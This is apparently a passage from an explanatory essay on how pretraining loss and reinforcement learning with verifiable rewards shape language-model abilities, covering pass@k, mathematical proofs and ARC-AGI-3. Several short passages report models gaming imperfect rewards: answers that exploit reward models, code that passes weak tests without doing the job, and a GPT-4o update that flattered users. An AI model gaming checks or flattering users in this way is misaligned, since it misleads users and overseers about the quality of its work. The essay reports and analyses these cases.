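Between the second row and the third, the loss falls by only 0.04, but the task goes from nearly impossible to fairly routine. Although real models can correct some of their mistakes, the example shows how abilities can seem to appear suddenly while the loss falls smoothly. It also shows that usefulness doesn't necessarily improve more slowly when the loss does.

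The average can also fall without helping the user, if the gains are all in tokens that don't matter, like the bloggers' odd word choices that Millidge mentions. In *Paloma*, Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) objected that researchers usually report a single perplexity for a mixture of very different kinds of text. Their benchmark measures how well a model fits each of 546 domains separately. Leading developers have published nothing comparable for their own models, so outsiders can't see where the recent gains are.

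Across different models, loss is still a good guide to capability. Ivanov used a simple formula based on the base model's loss and the finished model's release date. It accounted for 90 percent of the variation in the 19 open models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests. The date mattered because newer models scored higher even at equal loss. The relationship between loss and scores may be partly indirect, since a laboratory that is good at pretraining is probably good at other parts of development.

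Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), similarly writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. GPT-4o and o3, two OpenAI models with roughly equal loss, have capability scores of 127 and 149, according to Lorica (2026) in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*.

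If lower loss brings greater ability, the sharp fall in OpenAI's loss should have been followed by a sharp rise in its models' test scores. Techkoll reports that METR found no such rise in either the Epoch index or METR's own. In December 2026, METR researchers suggested a possible reason. Both indices let models write freely before they answer, and models differ in how much they gain from writing more tokens. OpenAI's earlier models could have kept improving because they made better use of written reasoning while the loss stayed flat, and the newer ones because the loss fell. Scores would then rise steadily even though the cause had changed. METR presents this as a hypothesis in an unfinished research note. Scoring the same 13 models under an equal limit on output tokens would test it directly.

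## How much ability comes from training after pretraining

OpenAI's pretraining loss stayed nearly flat between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so Mowshowitz credits almost all of the company's progress in that period to post-training and the shift to reasoning models. The main new method was reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. It raises scores, but researchers disagree about whether it adds abilities or only makes better use of those the model gained in pretraining.

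### Sampling, checking and reinforcing

Each training task pairs a question with a checker, a program that compares the model's final answer with the known one or runs tests on its code. *ReSyn* (2026) describes the training loop:

1. The model writes several answers to one question. It picks its tokens partly at random, so the answers differ.
2. The checker gives each answer a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't.
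3. An algorithm adjusts the weights to make the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely.
4. The updated model moves on to the next question.

The standard algorithm, according to *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026), is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which compares each answer with the others in its group. The push that answer i receives is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

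where rᵢ is the answer's reward. If two of eight answers are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct answer then gets 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Training raises the probability of every token in the correct answers, including any pointless detours, because the checker only looks at the result. Over many questions, helpful steps appear in correct answers more often than detours do, so the helpful steps gain most.

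In January 2025 DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model, without first training it to imitate good answers. The resulting model, R1-Zero, raised its single-attempt accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition, from 15.6 to 71 percent. It also began to write longer answers and go back over its own work.

### When correct answers are too rare

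If all the answers in a group are wrong, every reward equals the mean and no answer gets a push. The same happens if all of them are right. The model therefore learns from a question only when it sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails. For groups of 16 answers, the odds are:

| Success rate per attempt | Chance of a group with right and wrong answers | Average information per attempt |
|---|---|---|
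| 50% | Nearly 100% | 1 bit |
| 10% | 81% | 0.47 bits |
| 1% | 15% | 0.08 bits |
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 0.01 bits |
| One in a million | 0.0016% | 0.00002 bits |

With a success rate of one in a million, the model would need about 62,500 groups of 16 attempts on average to get one correct answer. At 10,000 tokens per attempt, that is 10 billion tokens for a single success, which might be a lucky guess. A worked solution written by a person would teach the model using far less compute, because next-token prediction corrects the model at every token.

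*Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* notes that rewards are especially sparse when a field or style of reasoning is new to the model. So even if reinforcement learning can create new abilities, pretraining largely determines the tasks on which it can start.

Rare successes can become common, though. Suppose a problem has six steps and the model gets each one right 10 percent of the time, so it solves the whole problem once in a million attempts. If practice on shorter problems raises its success at each step to 50 percent, it will solve the long problem once in 64 attempts, which is often enough to learn from. Developers therefore try to choose tasks just within a model's reach and make them harder as it improves.

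### GPT-4o and o3

The clearest evidence about the size of the effect comes from OpenAI models with nearly the same pretraining loss. Anthropic scored them on its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* calls the AECI. Both versions use item response theory, a method from educational testing that places models and tests on one scale. In its basic form,

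expected score on a test = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty and a is how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. For example, if a test has a difficulty of 140 and a is 0.1, a model with a capability of 127 should score 21 percent and a model with a capability of 149 should score 71 percent.

The losses and Anthropic's scores below come from Faisal's *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (2026). The last column comes from Epoch AI.

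| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index | Public index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 | 128.8 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 | 142.7 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 | 147.1 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.6 |

The gap between GPT-4o and o3 is 22 points on Anthropic's index and 18 on the public one. The gap between GPT-3.5 Turbo and the original GPT-4 is only about 13 points on the public index, so post-training raised the score more here than a whole new generation of model did.

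The comparison does not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. OpenAI says only that it trained o3 and its relatives with large-scale reinforcement learning on chains of thought. AI Futures Project's best guess, in *Making sense of OpenAI's models*, is that OpenAI also fine-tuned its reasoning models on high-quality data. Part of the 22 points comes from o3's long chain of thought, although a model has to learn to use that extra computation well.

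GPT-4.5 shows that pretraining still helped. It scored 10 points higher than GPT-4o, with a slightly lower loss and no comparable training in reasoning. But OpenAI released it nine months after GPT-4o, so improvements in ordinary post-training may explain some of the difference.

Other companies' models show the same pattern. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses and scored 130, 133 and 140. DeepSeek has said that it built R1, the finished model that followed R1-Zero, on the same base model as DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek-V3 scores 133.1 on the public index, and R1 scores 139.7.

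Anthropic cited these figures in its reply to OpenAI's proposal that developers agree on common limits based partly on loss. Kaplan argues that a given loss tends to set a minimum for a model's capability but no maximum. A limit on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped the more capable o3. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), he also warned that companies would respond by using more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to make models behave in unintended ways. The warning makes sense only if reinforcement learning can replace much of pretraining.

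The timing of progress also suggests that training after pretraining has a large effect. Epoch AI finds that the best scores on its index have risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, while the best scores of non-reasoning models have risen by 6 points a year. In a late 2026 addition to *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist wrote that the 2024 acceleration was confined to OpenAI. Progress in Anthropic's models sped up by a similar factor, about two, in late 2025. To nostalgebraist, it looks as if OpenAI began using large-scale reinforcement learning first and Anthropic followed. METR's investigators put more weight on AI automating research at Anthropic, and the public scores aren't enough to tell the two explanations apart.

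### Drawing out or adding

Raschka's formula, that pretraining supplies knowledge and post-training gives access to it, summarizes the elicitation view. On this view, the base model already contains good and bad ways of reasoning, because the internet contains both, and reinforcement learning makes the good ones more likely. Pachocki's claim that developers are harnessing what pretraining created fits this view. o3's score does not refute it, because a model that could already solve a problem once in 50 attempts would score much higher if training made it succeed nearly every time.

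The rival view is that trial and error can build abilities the base model didn't have. A language model that practices writing proofs or programs, with each attempt checked, might discover new methods, as AlphaZero did in chess.

If the elicitation view is right, the pretraining claim holds in a strong form, because nearly all of the model's abilities would come from broad text. But the sufficiency claim would then be harder to defend, because reinforcement learning could not take a model past what its pretraining contained. If trial and error instead creates abilities, models could use it to get past the limits of human text, which would help the sufficiency claim. The pretraining claim would then be weaker, saying only that pretraining is a very good starting point.

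Part of the pretraining claim is that little further training is needed, but the amount used has grown. DeepSeek's published figures imply that post-training R1 took about 5 percent as many processor-hours as training V3. Six months after R1's release, in July 2025, xAI presented a chart in which Grok 4's reinforcement learning used about as much computation as its pretraining.

One argument for elicitation is that rewards carry little information. A verdict of right or wrong carries at most one bit, so a million verdicts carry at most 125 kilobytes, about the size of a short novel when compressed. Nobody could learn organic chemistry from that alone, but a small amount of feedback can be enough when the learner can work out the rest. AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess against itself. The results of those games fit in nine megabytes, and together with the rules and a search program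 they were enough to produce superhuman play.

### Counting successes over many attempts

Researchers try to settle the dispute with a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model's chance of success on a problem is p, and its attempts are independent, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

To estimate it, researchers generate n answers, count the correct ones, c, and calculate the chance that k answers drawn from the n include at least one of them:

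pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. For example, if one of ten answers is correct, pass@5 is 50 percent.

Reinforcement learning can make a model more reliable but able to solve fewer problems, which raises its pass@1 and lowers its pass@128. Suppose a base model has a 5 percent chance of solving each of 100 problems. After reinforcement learning, it has a 90 percent chance on 70 of them and no chance on the other 30. Its pass@1 has risen from 5 to 63 percent. But with 128 attempts at each problem, the base model would solve nearly all 100, while the trained model would never solve more than 70.

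Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and questions about images. For the mathematics, they used Qwen and Llama models with 7 to 32 billion weights. The models trained with reinforcement learning did better with one attempt or a few, but the earlier versions overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of mathematics problems, a 32-billion-weight base model was about 9 points ahead of its reinforcement-trained version at 128 attempts. The number of problems a model could solve in 256 attempts also fell as reinforcement learning went on.

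A model given many attempts could reach a correct answer by guessing. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would have a 64 percent chance of including the right answer to any given question. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to problems that the models rarely solved. In a set of school-level problems, the base model had solved 25 of these harder ones, and it had used valid reasoning at least once on 24 of them. They also found that the base models gave fairly high probability to the trained models' solutions, which suggests that training had mostly selected among lines of reasoning the base models already had.

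Distillation, in which a model learns to imitate a stronger model's solutions, did widen the range of problems a model could solve. DeepSeek had reported a similar contrast between reinforcement learning and distillation. A 32-billion-weight Qwen model scored 47 percent on the 2024 AIME after reinforcement learning, and 72.6 percent when trained to imitate R1 instead.

Two other results from 2025 favor elicitation. Rulin Shao and colleagues trained a Qwen mathematics model with random rewards, and its score on a standard test rose by 21 points, compared with 29 points for correct rewards. Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so they must have brought out habits the model already had. Llama models gained little or nothing from random rewards, however, and later work suggested that Qwen's training data included many of the test questions. Aayush Karan and Yilun Du sampled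 from a base model, without further training, in a way that favors answers with a high overall probability. On several tests, this came close to the results of reinforcement learning or beat them.

### Evidence that training can add something

Yue and colleagues tested fairly small models after fairly short training. In *ProRL* (2025), Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a 1.5-billion-weight model for more than 2,000 steps on 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic and following instructions. They limited how far the model could drift from a reference copy, and replaced the copy periodically so that learning could continue. On some logic puzzles, the starting model failed no matter how many attempts it had, while the trained model succeeded consistently. The range of problems the model could solve grew most where the starting model was weak. In mathematics, where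 the starting model was already strong, the range sometimes shrank, as Yue and colleagues had found. However, the starting model had already learned from R1's solutions, so *ProRL* shows what reinforcement learning added to a distilled model rather than to a model that had only been pretrained.

Xumeng Wen and colleagues questioned the measure instead. They counted an attempt as a success only if another model judged both the answer and the reasoning correct. On recent AIME problems, the trained model stayed ahead of its base model even with 1,024 attempts, so some of the successes the base model reached only after many attempts were probably lucky. Yue and colleagues reached a different result by reading the solutions themselves, but they checked only a few dozen problems.

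Experiments with invented tasks give cleaner evidence, because researchers know what the model has seen. Lifan Yuan and colleagues (2025) taught a language model a set of made-up functions, with meaningless names, that rearrange strings of letters. They then used reinforcement learning on problems that applied one function to the result of another. This gave the model a new ability to combine the functions reliably, and it learned to handle longer chains than it had practiced. It did not learn to handle longer chains by practicing single functions or by imitating correct answers to the same two-function problems.

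In December 2025, Charlie Zhang, Graham Neubig and Xiang Yue trained small models from scratch on artificial arithmetic problems, which let them control the pretraining as well. Reinforcement learning raised pass@128 on problems slightly beyond what the model could already do, but not on problems it had mastered or on those far out of reach. It could help the model apply a skill to another kind of story problem, but only if pretraining had included at least a few examples of that kind.

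*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) turns this into a training method. The method uses pass@k to find problems at or beyond the edge of a model's ability, has a teacher guide the model with them, and then uses reinforcement learning to make the new ways of reasoning reliable. It raised both pass@1 and pass@256 for Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek base models. But the new ways of reasoning came from the teacher, so the result is better evidence for post-training as a whole than for trial and error.

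Most of these findings are consistent with each other. Short training in a subject that pretraining covered well mainly makes a model more reliable. Longer training on suitable tasks can combine existing skills into new ones, and each new combination lets the model solve harder tasks. "Elicitation" is a poor word for this, since a base model that would need a billion attempts to find a proof can't prove the theorem in any useful sense. Yue and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem, noting that random typing would also produce every correct solution given astronomically many attempts. Anyone who claims that an ability was already in the base model therefore has to say how many attempts they allow.

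The pretraining claim holds only in a weaker form than its supporters usually state. Pretraining supplies the component skills and makes the first successes possible, but some of the most valuable abilities of current models may need a large amount of further training. Tests of small models can't show how much of the ability of models like o3 comes from that further training, and OpenAI has not published pass@k curves for its base models.

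### From checkable tasks to the rest

Most paid work can't be checked automatically. The sufficiency claim holds for such work only if skills learned on checkable tasks carry over to it or developers find another source of training rewards.

Maggie Huan and colleagues (2025) tested more than 20 open reasoning models and found that most that had improved at mathematics had gained little in other fields, and some had become worse. They then trained one Qwen model on mathematics alone in two ways. The version trained to imitate worked solutions lost some of its general ability. The version trained by reinforcement learning also improved at other kinds of reasoning, and it kept its skills in conversation and following instructions. A likely reason is that reinforcement learning starts from the model's own answers and changes its behavior less.

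This is some evidence for the sufficiency claim, but the other tests also had answers that a program could score. They didn't measure whether the model had become better at planning a lesson or judging which of two legal arguments a court would accept. A convincing test would be to train a model on mathematics and code alone, then have experts compare its work in such fields from before and after the training, without knowing which was which.

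Tests of progress have the same bias. Epoch AI warns that the acceleration it found may not extend to tasks whose results are hard to verify. The 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 could therefore overstate how much better o3 is at ordinary office work.

Developers can also extend rewards to tasks that have no checker. The oldest method is to train a second network, called a reward model, on people's choices between pairs of answers, and let it score new ones. The reward model is only an approximation of what people want, so a model that trains against it for long enough will find answers that score well and are bad. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this in 2022. They let a large reward model stand in for human judgment and trained smaller ones to imitate it. As a language model trained against a small one, its quality according to the large one followed

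R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

where d measures how far the language model has moved from its starting point, and α and β depend on the reward model. If α is 1 and β is 0.4, quality peaks at a distance of about 4.5 and is back at its starting level by about 12, while the small reward model's score keeps rising. A mathematics checker doesn't wear out in this way, which is a major reason why reinforcement learning has gone so much further in mathematics.

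The problem also occurs in products. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and endorsed their bad ideas. The company said that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had weakened other rewards that limited flattery.

Another method breaks a vague judgment into smaller ones. For a question about chest pain, a doctor might write a list requiring the answer to ask how long the pain has lasted, mention the signs of a heart attack and say when to call an ambulance. A language model then checks the answer against each item. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal et al., 2025) found that such lists worked better for training on medical questions than a single overall rating. But experts have to know what belongs on the list, and training doesn't reward the model for anything the list leaves out.

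When Moonshot trained Kimi K2, the model judged its own answers to open-ended requests, and the developers kept training it as a judge on tasks where a program could check its verdicts. They hoped that learning to judge accurately in mathematics would make it a better judge of essays. *SARL* (2026) instead rewards the structure of the model's reasoning. This requires no correct answers or checker, but it can reward a well-organized argument that is wrong.

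Developers need to design tasks carefully even when a checker can score the answers. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic has thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some of its models' recent misbehavior. For instance, a programming task with weak tests rewards code that passes the tests without doing the job. If developers make such mistakes where success is easy to define, they will probably make more when designing tasks for management or teaching, where the effects of a bad decision may take years to show.

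## New problems and reliable work

Mathematics is the clearest test of whether training can take a model beyond what people have written, because it has the best automatic checkers. Training did this in 2026, and by autumn one model was also solving unfamiliar games in fewer moves than most people. But the same kind of model still sometimes miscounts the coffee mugs in a photograph.

### Proofs that people had not found

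The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as air and water move:

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f, with ∇·u = 0

Here u is the fluid's velocity at each place and time, p is the pressure, ν is the viscosity (how strongly the fluid resists flowing) and f is any outside force, such as stirring. The condition at the end means the fluid doesn't compress. The viscosity term evens out differences in velocity, while the term (u·∇)u lets a flow carry its own motion along and sometimes concentrate it in ever smaller regions. For about 90 years nobody knew whether this concentration could overcome the smoothing effect of viscosity and make a smooth three-dimensional flow break down after a finite time.

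OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that it can. An internal OpenAI system found the proof, and the company released it with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Conover's *AI may have solved one of math's biggest puzzles, raising controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI used thousands of agents to work on the question.

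The outside force matters here. Anyone can write down a flow that breaks down and then calculate the force that would produce it, by moving all the other terms to one side of the equation. But that force normally becomes infinite too, which makes the exercise pointless. It is hard to find a flow whose other terms cancel so well that the force stays smooth even at the moment of breakdown. The official statement of the problem, which carries a $1 million prize, allows such a force in a proof of breakdown. Howlett calls this a controversial loophole in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* The proof doesn't settle whether a fluid can break down without an outside force.

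A model that had read the literature probably also had a promising direction to start from. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had spent several years constructing breakdowns with rougher forces. In August 2026 two mathematicians, with a lot of help from language models, extended this work to smooth forces for the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity.

OpenAI's work on matrix multiplication went against the literature instead. Multiplying two n-by-n matrices row by column takes about n³ multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two 2-by-2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. The trick still works if the four entries are themselves blocks of a larger matrix, so a program can split each matrix into four blocks, multiply blocks seven times, and split those blocks again. Doubling n then increases the work by a factor of 7 instead of 8, and the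 exponent falls from 3 to log₂ 7, or about 2.81. Later researchers lowered it much further:

| Method | Exponent | Increase in work when n doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Row by column | 3 | 8 times |
| Strassen, 1969 | 2.81 | 7 times |
| Best before October 2026 | About 2.37 | 5.2 times |
| OpenAI, 2026 | 2.25 | 4.8 times |

The exponent can't be lower than 2, because the answer has n² entries, and many specialists expected it to be exactly 2. In October 2026 OpenAI published a method with an exponent of 9/4. Shpilka (2026) soon explained it to other computer scientists in *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*. On November 24 OpenAI followed with a 111-page proof that no method can do better, described by Maier (2026) in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. This lower bound is arguably the more impressive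 result. A long enough search might come across a faster method, but a lower bound has to rule out every possible method, including those nobody has thought of.

Among many other results, Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, and GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture. The conjecture says that in any network that stays connected when any one link fails, some collection of loops uses every link exactly twice. Companies publicize successes like these more than failures, so a test with a fixed set of problems is a useful check. In the second round of one such test, First Proof, the best model solved six or seven of the ten research problems in June 2026 (Howlett, 2026, *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*).

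The results of 2026 show that a model can establish an important fact that is missing from its training text. This refutes the interesting version of the claim that models only recombine that text. The claim is still trivially true in the sense that every proof, including those people write, combines known rules of inference. The result on the matrix exponent also counts against Millidge's worry that a better predictor just gets closer to what people would write, since most people who wrote about the exponent thought it was probably 2. Reinforcement learning with a checker probably made this possible, and the sufficiency claim allows for such training.

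### Questions and explanations

A model that proves theorems may still depend on people to tell it which theorems are worth proving. In *Mathematics is Much More than Proof*, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that asking the right question or opening a new field is deeper work than proving theorems. Machines took over numerical calculation in the 20th century and much of algebra after that, and Ord expects them to take over proof too, without ending mathematics.

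Ord points out that nobody can find good questions by sorting through every possible question. There are about 10¹³⁶ ways to fill an 80-character line from a set of 50 symbols, compared with roughly 10⁸⁰ particles in the observable universe. Most of these lines are nonsense, but the meaningful ones are still too many to consider one by one, and mathematicians somehow go almost directly to the interesting ones.

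Ord also measures how much of a theorem is already present in the question. A yes-or-no question contains all but one bit of the information in the theorem that answers it. If a theorem takes 200 bits to write down, whoever asked the question supplied 199 of them. This measures information, not effort. The Navier–Stokes question stayed open for about 90 years even though only one bit was missing.

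New fields go further, because they let people ask questions that nobody could have expressed before. Ord's best example is the 19th-century expansion of geometry to curved spaces, higher dimensions and fractals. Somebody could have explained the main ideas to Euclid in an afternoon by drawing in the sand, but nobody thought of them for two thousand years.

The example also shows that hardly any people ever do this, so it is a demanding standard for a machine that only has to match people. Ord claims only that there is very little evidence on whether AI can meet it. Researchers have no good test for asking the right questions, so they also have no good reward for training it. Ord allows that models might have learned the skill without being trained for it directly, from mathematics texts or while learning to prove things. This is plausible for small questions, because a long proof usually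 depends on intermediate results, and a model has to guess which ones would help before it can prove them.

Ord has therefore identified a gap in training, and developers could start to close it. For example, they could reward a model for a definition or lemma that makes many later proofs shorter, since a program can measure proof length. This reward would favor ideas that soon prove useful, so it might not have rewarded work on curved geometry, which physicists didn't use until decades later. But nothing in Ord's argument suggests that a transformer couldn't learn from a better reward.

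In *LLMs can't jump*, Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind makes a stronger claim about science (Zahavy, 2026). Following the philosopher Charles Peirce, he divides reasoning into deduction, induction and abduction. A gardener who knows that rain wets the lawn and that it rained last night uses deduction to conclude that the lawn is wet. One who finds the lawn wet after fifty rainy nights uses induction to conclude that rain wets lawns. One who sees a wet lawn and guesses that it rained uses abduction, which is guessing at an explanation. In the most creative form of abduction, the explanation is a new law of nature. Zahavy thinks that language models are good at induction and getting good at deduction, but are "structurally incapable" of this creative kind of abduction.

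Zahavy's example is Einstein's general relativity. When Einstein started on it in 1907, Newton's theory of gravity fitted the measurements almost perfectly. The one known anomaly was a slow shift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had blamed on an undiscovered planet they named Vulcan. A system trained to reduce its prediction error would have had almost no error left to reduce, and it could have removed the rest more easily by adding a planet than by rebuilding space and time. Einstein instead started from a thought experiment, and realized that acceleration feels like gravity.

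Zahavy accepts that a current model could plausibly have done much of the work that followed. Given Einstein's assumptions of 1915, it might derive general relativity and the orbit of Mercury. It might even find the mistake that led Einstein and Marcel Grossmann to abandon nearly correct equations and delayed them by two years.

The argument is a good objection to the idea that discovery is only compression, but it doesn't establish a structural limit. Einstein had no error signal from the data either, so a lack of one can't make discovery impossible. Something else has to guide the search, and for Einstein it was a contradiction between Newton's instant action at a distance and the new theories of electric and magnetic fields. Zahavy agrees that a model could find that contradiction in the literature, but thinks that choosing a new axiom to resolve it requires simulating the physical world.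 However, people can describe a thought experiment about a falling elevator in a paragraph, and a model can reason about it in a chain of thought. Zahavy's remedy, world models that learn from several kinds of data, might also be an extension of the recipe.

Researchers could test whether a model can invent new explanations by training it only on text from before 1905 and giving it the physics problems of the time. Far less text survives from then, so the model might fail only because it had too little to learn from. Until a model passes such a test, there will be less evidence that the recipe can produce this ability than any other.

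### Puzzles without instructions

Chollet defines intelligence by how well a system learns something new, and he built the ARC-AGI tests to measure that. Each puzzle in the original 2019 version shows a few pairs of colored grids. The same unstated rule, such as filling each enclosed area with yellow, turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has a different rule, but the rules rely only on basic ideas such as objects, counting and symmetry.

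GPT-3 scored zero on these puzzles. In December 2024 an early version of OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5 percent using a very large amount of computation. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has puzzles that combine several rules. At least two people had solved each one within two attempts, while o3 scored about 3 percent. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning score in an annual contest on these puzzles, where programs have to run offline, rose from 24.03 percent in 2025 to 91.25 percent in 2026, and that four teams passed the 85 percent needed for the grand prize.

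ARC-AGI-3, which came out in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with games. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues explain that a player gets a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colors and a set of allowed actions, but isn't given the rules, the goal or a list of objects. The player has to try things, guess what counts as winning and plan accordingly. People can solve all of the games. The score compares the number of actions a system takes on each level with the number people need the first time they play. A score of 100 percent means the system finished every level at least as efficiently as people did.

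The best scores rose from almost nothing in nine months:

| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Setup that keeps earlier reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Best at launch | 0.51% | |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

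In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The other setup also preserves its hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how much these two settings helped GPT-5.6 Sol. In one game, no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels with both settings on. The second setup is the fairer comparison with people, who remember what they were thinking a moment ago. The low scores were in large part due to the software discarding the models' reasoning, though in the summer of 2026 someone could easily have read them as proof that language models can't adapt to new situations.

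GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median tested person on 96 percent of levels, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. It did so by turning each game into a compact set of logical rules, and it invented its own shorthand for tracking the game and planning moves. In the standard setup, Astra scored 38.6 percent for about $48,000 at medium effort and 62.7 percent for $26,000 at maximum effort. Thinking longer cost less because Astra wasted fewer actions.

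Zeng and colleagues had already made older models work this way. Their software, Schema, has a model write the game's rules as a program, check the program against everything that has happened so far, and use it to plan its moves. With Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, Schema scored 99 percent on the public games without changing the models' weights. The score is slightly inflated because the researchers used the stronger model to rerun games that had gone badly and kept the better result.

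These results are hard to reconcile with the prediction that models will fail whenever stored patterns no longer help. However, the format has been public since March, so developers could have trained their models on similar games, which would explain part of the jump between July and September. But the scored games were still new to the models, and people who have played many video games also do better at a new one.

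The puzzles are weaker evidence about the value of internet text, because a transformer can learn a good deal about them without reading anything. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small transformer from scratch on only ARC puzzles, using one graphics card for an hour and a half. It solved 44 percent of the original puzzles and 7 percent of ARC-AGI-2. Faisal mentions a model with 76 million weights, also trained from scratch, that reached 35.69 percent on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2. These results support the architecture claim but not the pretraining claim. ARC-AGI-4, planned for early 2027, will test whether systems can create new ideas as well as apply known ones, which is close to what Ord and Zahavy think is missing.

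### Maps that work and maps that are right

Astra wrote down its model of each game, so people could read it. A network's model of the world, if it has one, is usually encoded in its vectors, and researchers have to devise experiments to find it.

Kenneth Li and colleagues did this in 2022 with Othello-GPT, the small network that learned the board game from the move lists of 20 million randomly generated games. They trained a second small network to read the state of each square from Othello-GPT's vectors, and its error rate was only 1.7 percent. This showed that the vectors contained the state of the board, but not that Othello-GPT used it. To test that, they edited the vectors mid-game to flip a piece from black to white. Othello-GPT's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board, even when no legal game could have produced that board.

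Keyon Vafa and colleagues found the opposite in 2024 with the New York driving directions. Their transformers predicted the directions well despite having a badly wrong map. The researchers then forced occasional detours, which a driver with a correct map could have handled by finding another route. For one model, a detour rate of only 1 percent cut the share of valid routes from nearly 100 percent to 67 percent.

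The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because the training data differed. Vafa and colleagues also tested Othello models, and the one trained on random games passed while the one trained on championship games failed. Models trained on random drives through New York also had better maps than models trained on the shortest routes. Good players and sensible drivers avoid strange situations, so their records fit many false maps as well as they fit the true one. Random games and drives reach many more situations and so rule out more of the false maps. Internet text is probably closer to the championship games, since most people write about ordinary situations.

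In 2025 Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on the orbits of planets in millions of simulated solar systems, and it predicted the planets' positions very accurately. They then fine-tuned it to output the force on each planet. Newton's law says that this force is proportional to the product of the two masses and falls with the square of the distance. The formula that best fitted the transformer's answers was nothing like Newton's, and it changed from one sample of solar systems to another. Zahavy cites the work as evidence that systems trained by induction learn shortcuts. But orbits can be predicted without forces, as Kepler did decades before Newton, so the training task didn't require the transformer to learn about them.

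Astra's game rules suggest how a model can do better. A network can't choose what it sees next during pretraining, but if an agent playing a game suspects that red tiles are dangerous, it can step on one and find out. LeCun and Sutton have long said that systems need to act to understand the world, and they seem to be right. In these games, though, a language model learned from its actions by writing down hypotheses and testing them, without a new training objective.

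### Mistakes over many steps

LeCun's other prediction was that language models could never be reliable over long tasks, because errors compound. If a model makes a fatal mistake with probability e at each step, and the steps are independent, its chance of completing n steps is

P(success) = (1 − e)ⁿ

| Error rate per step | 100 steps | 500 steps | 5,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.7% | Almost none |
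| 0.1% | 90% | 61% | 0.7% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 95% | 61% |

Like the earlier calculation about long multiplications, the formula leaves out checking. Suppose a check after every step catches 90 percent of mistakes and never rejects good work, and the model retries any step that fails. With an original error rate of 1 percent, about one step in a thousand now goes wrong unnoticed, and the chance of completing 500 steps rises from 0.7 to 60 percent. This kind of checking lets the model complete longer tasks but doesn't remove the limit on their length, since the chance of completing 5,000 steps is still below 1 percent.

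A perfect check solves this problem, and frequent checks greatly reduce the work. If a program can check only the finished result of 500 steps, the model will need about 152 attempts on average to succeed, or 76,000 steps. If the program can also check each section of 50 steps, a section passes about 60 percent of the time and the model repeats only the sections that fail, so the whole job takes about 830 steps. The work then grows in proportion to the length of the job instead of exponentially. Formal mathematics works roughly this way, because a model can have each lemma checked before building on it, and this is why proofs can be so long.

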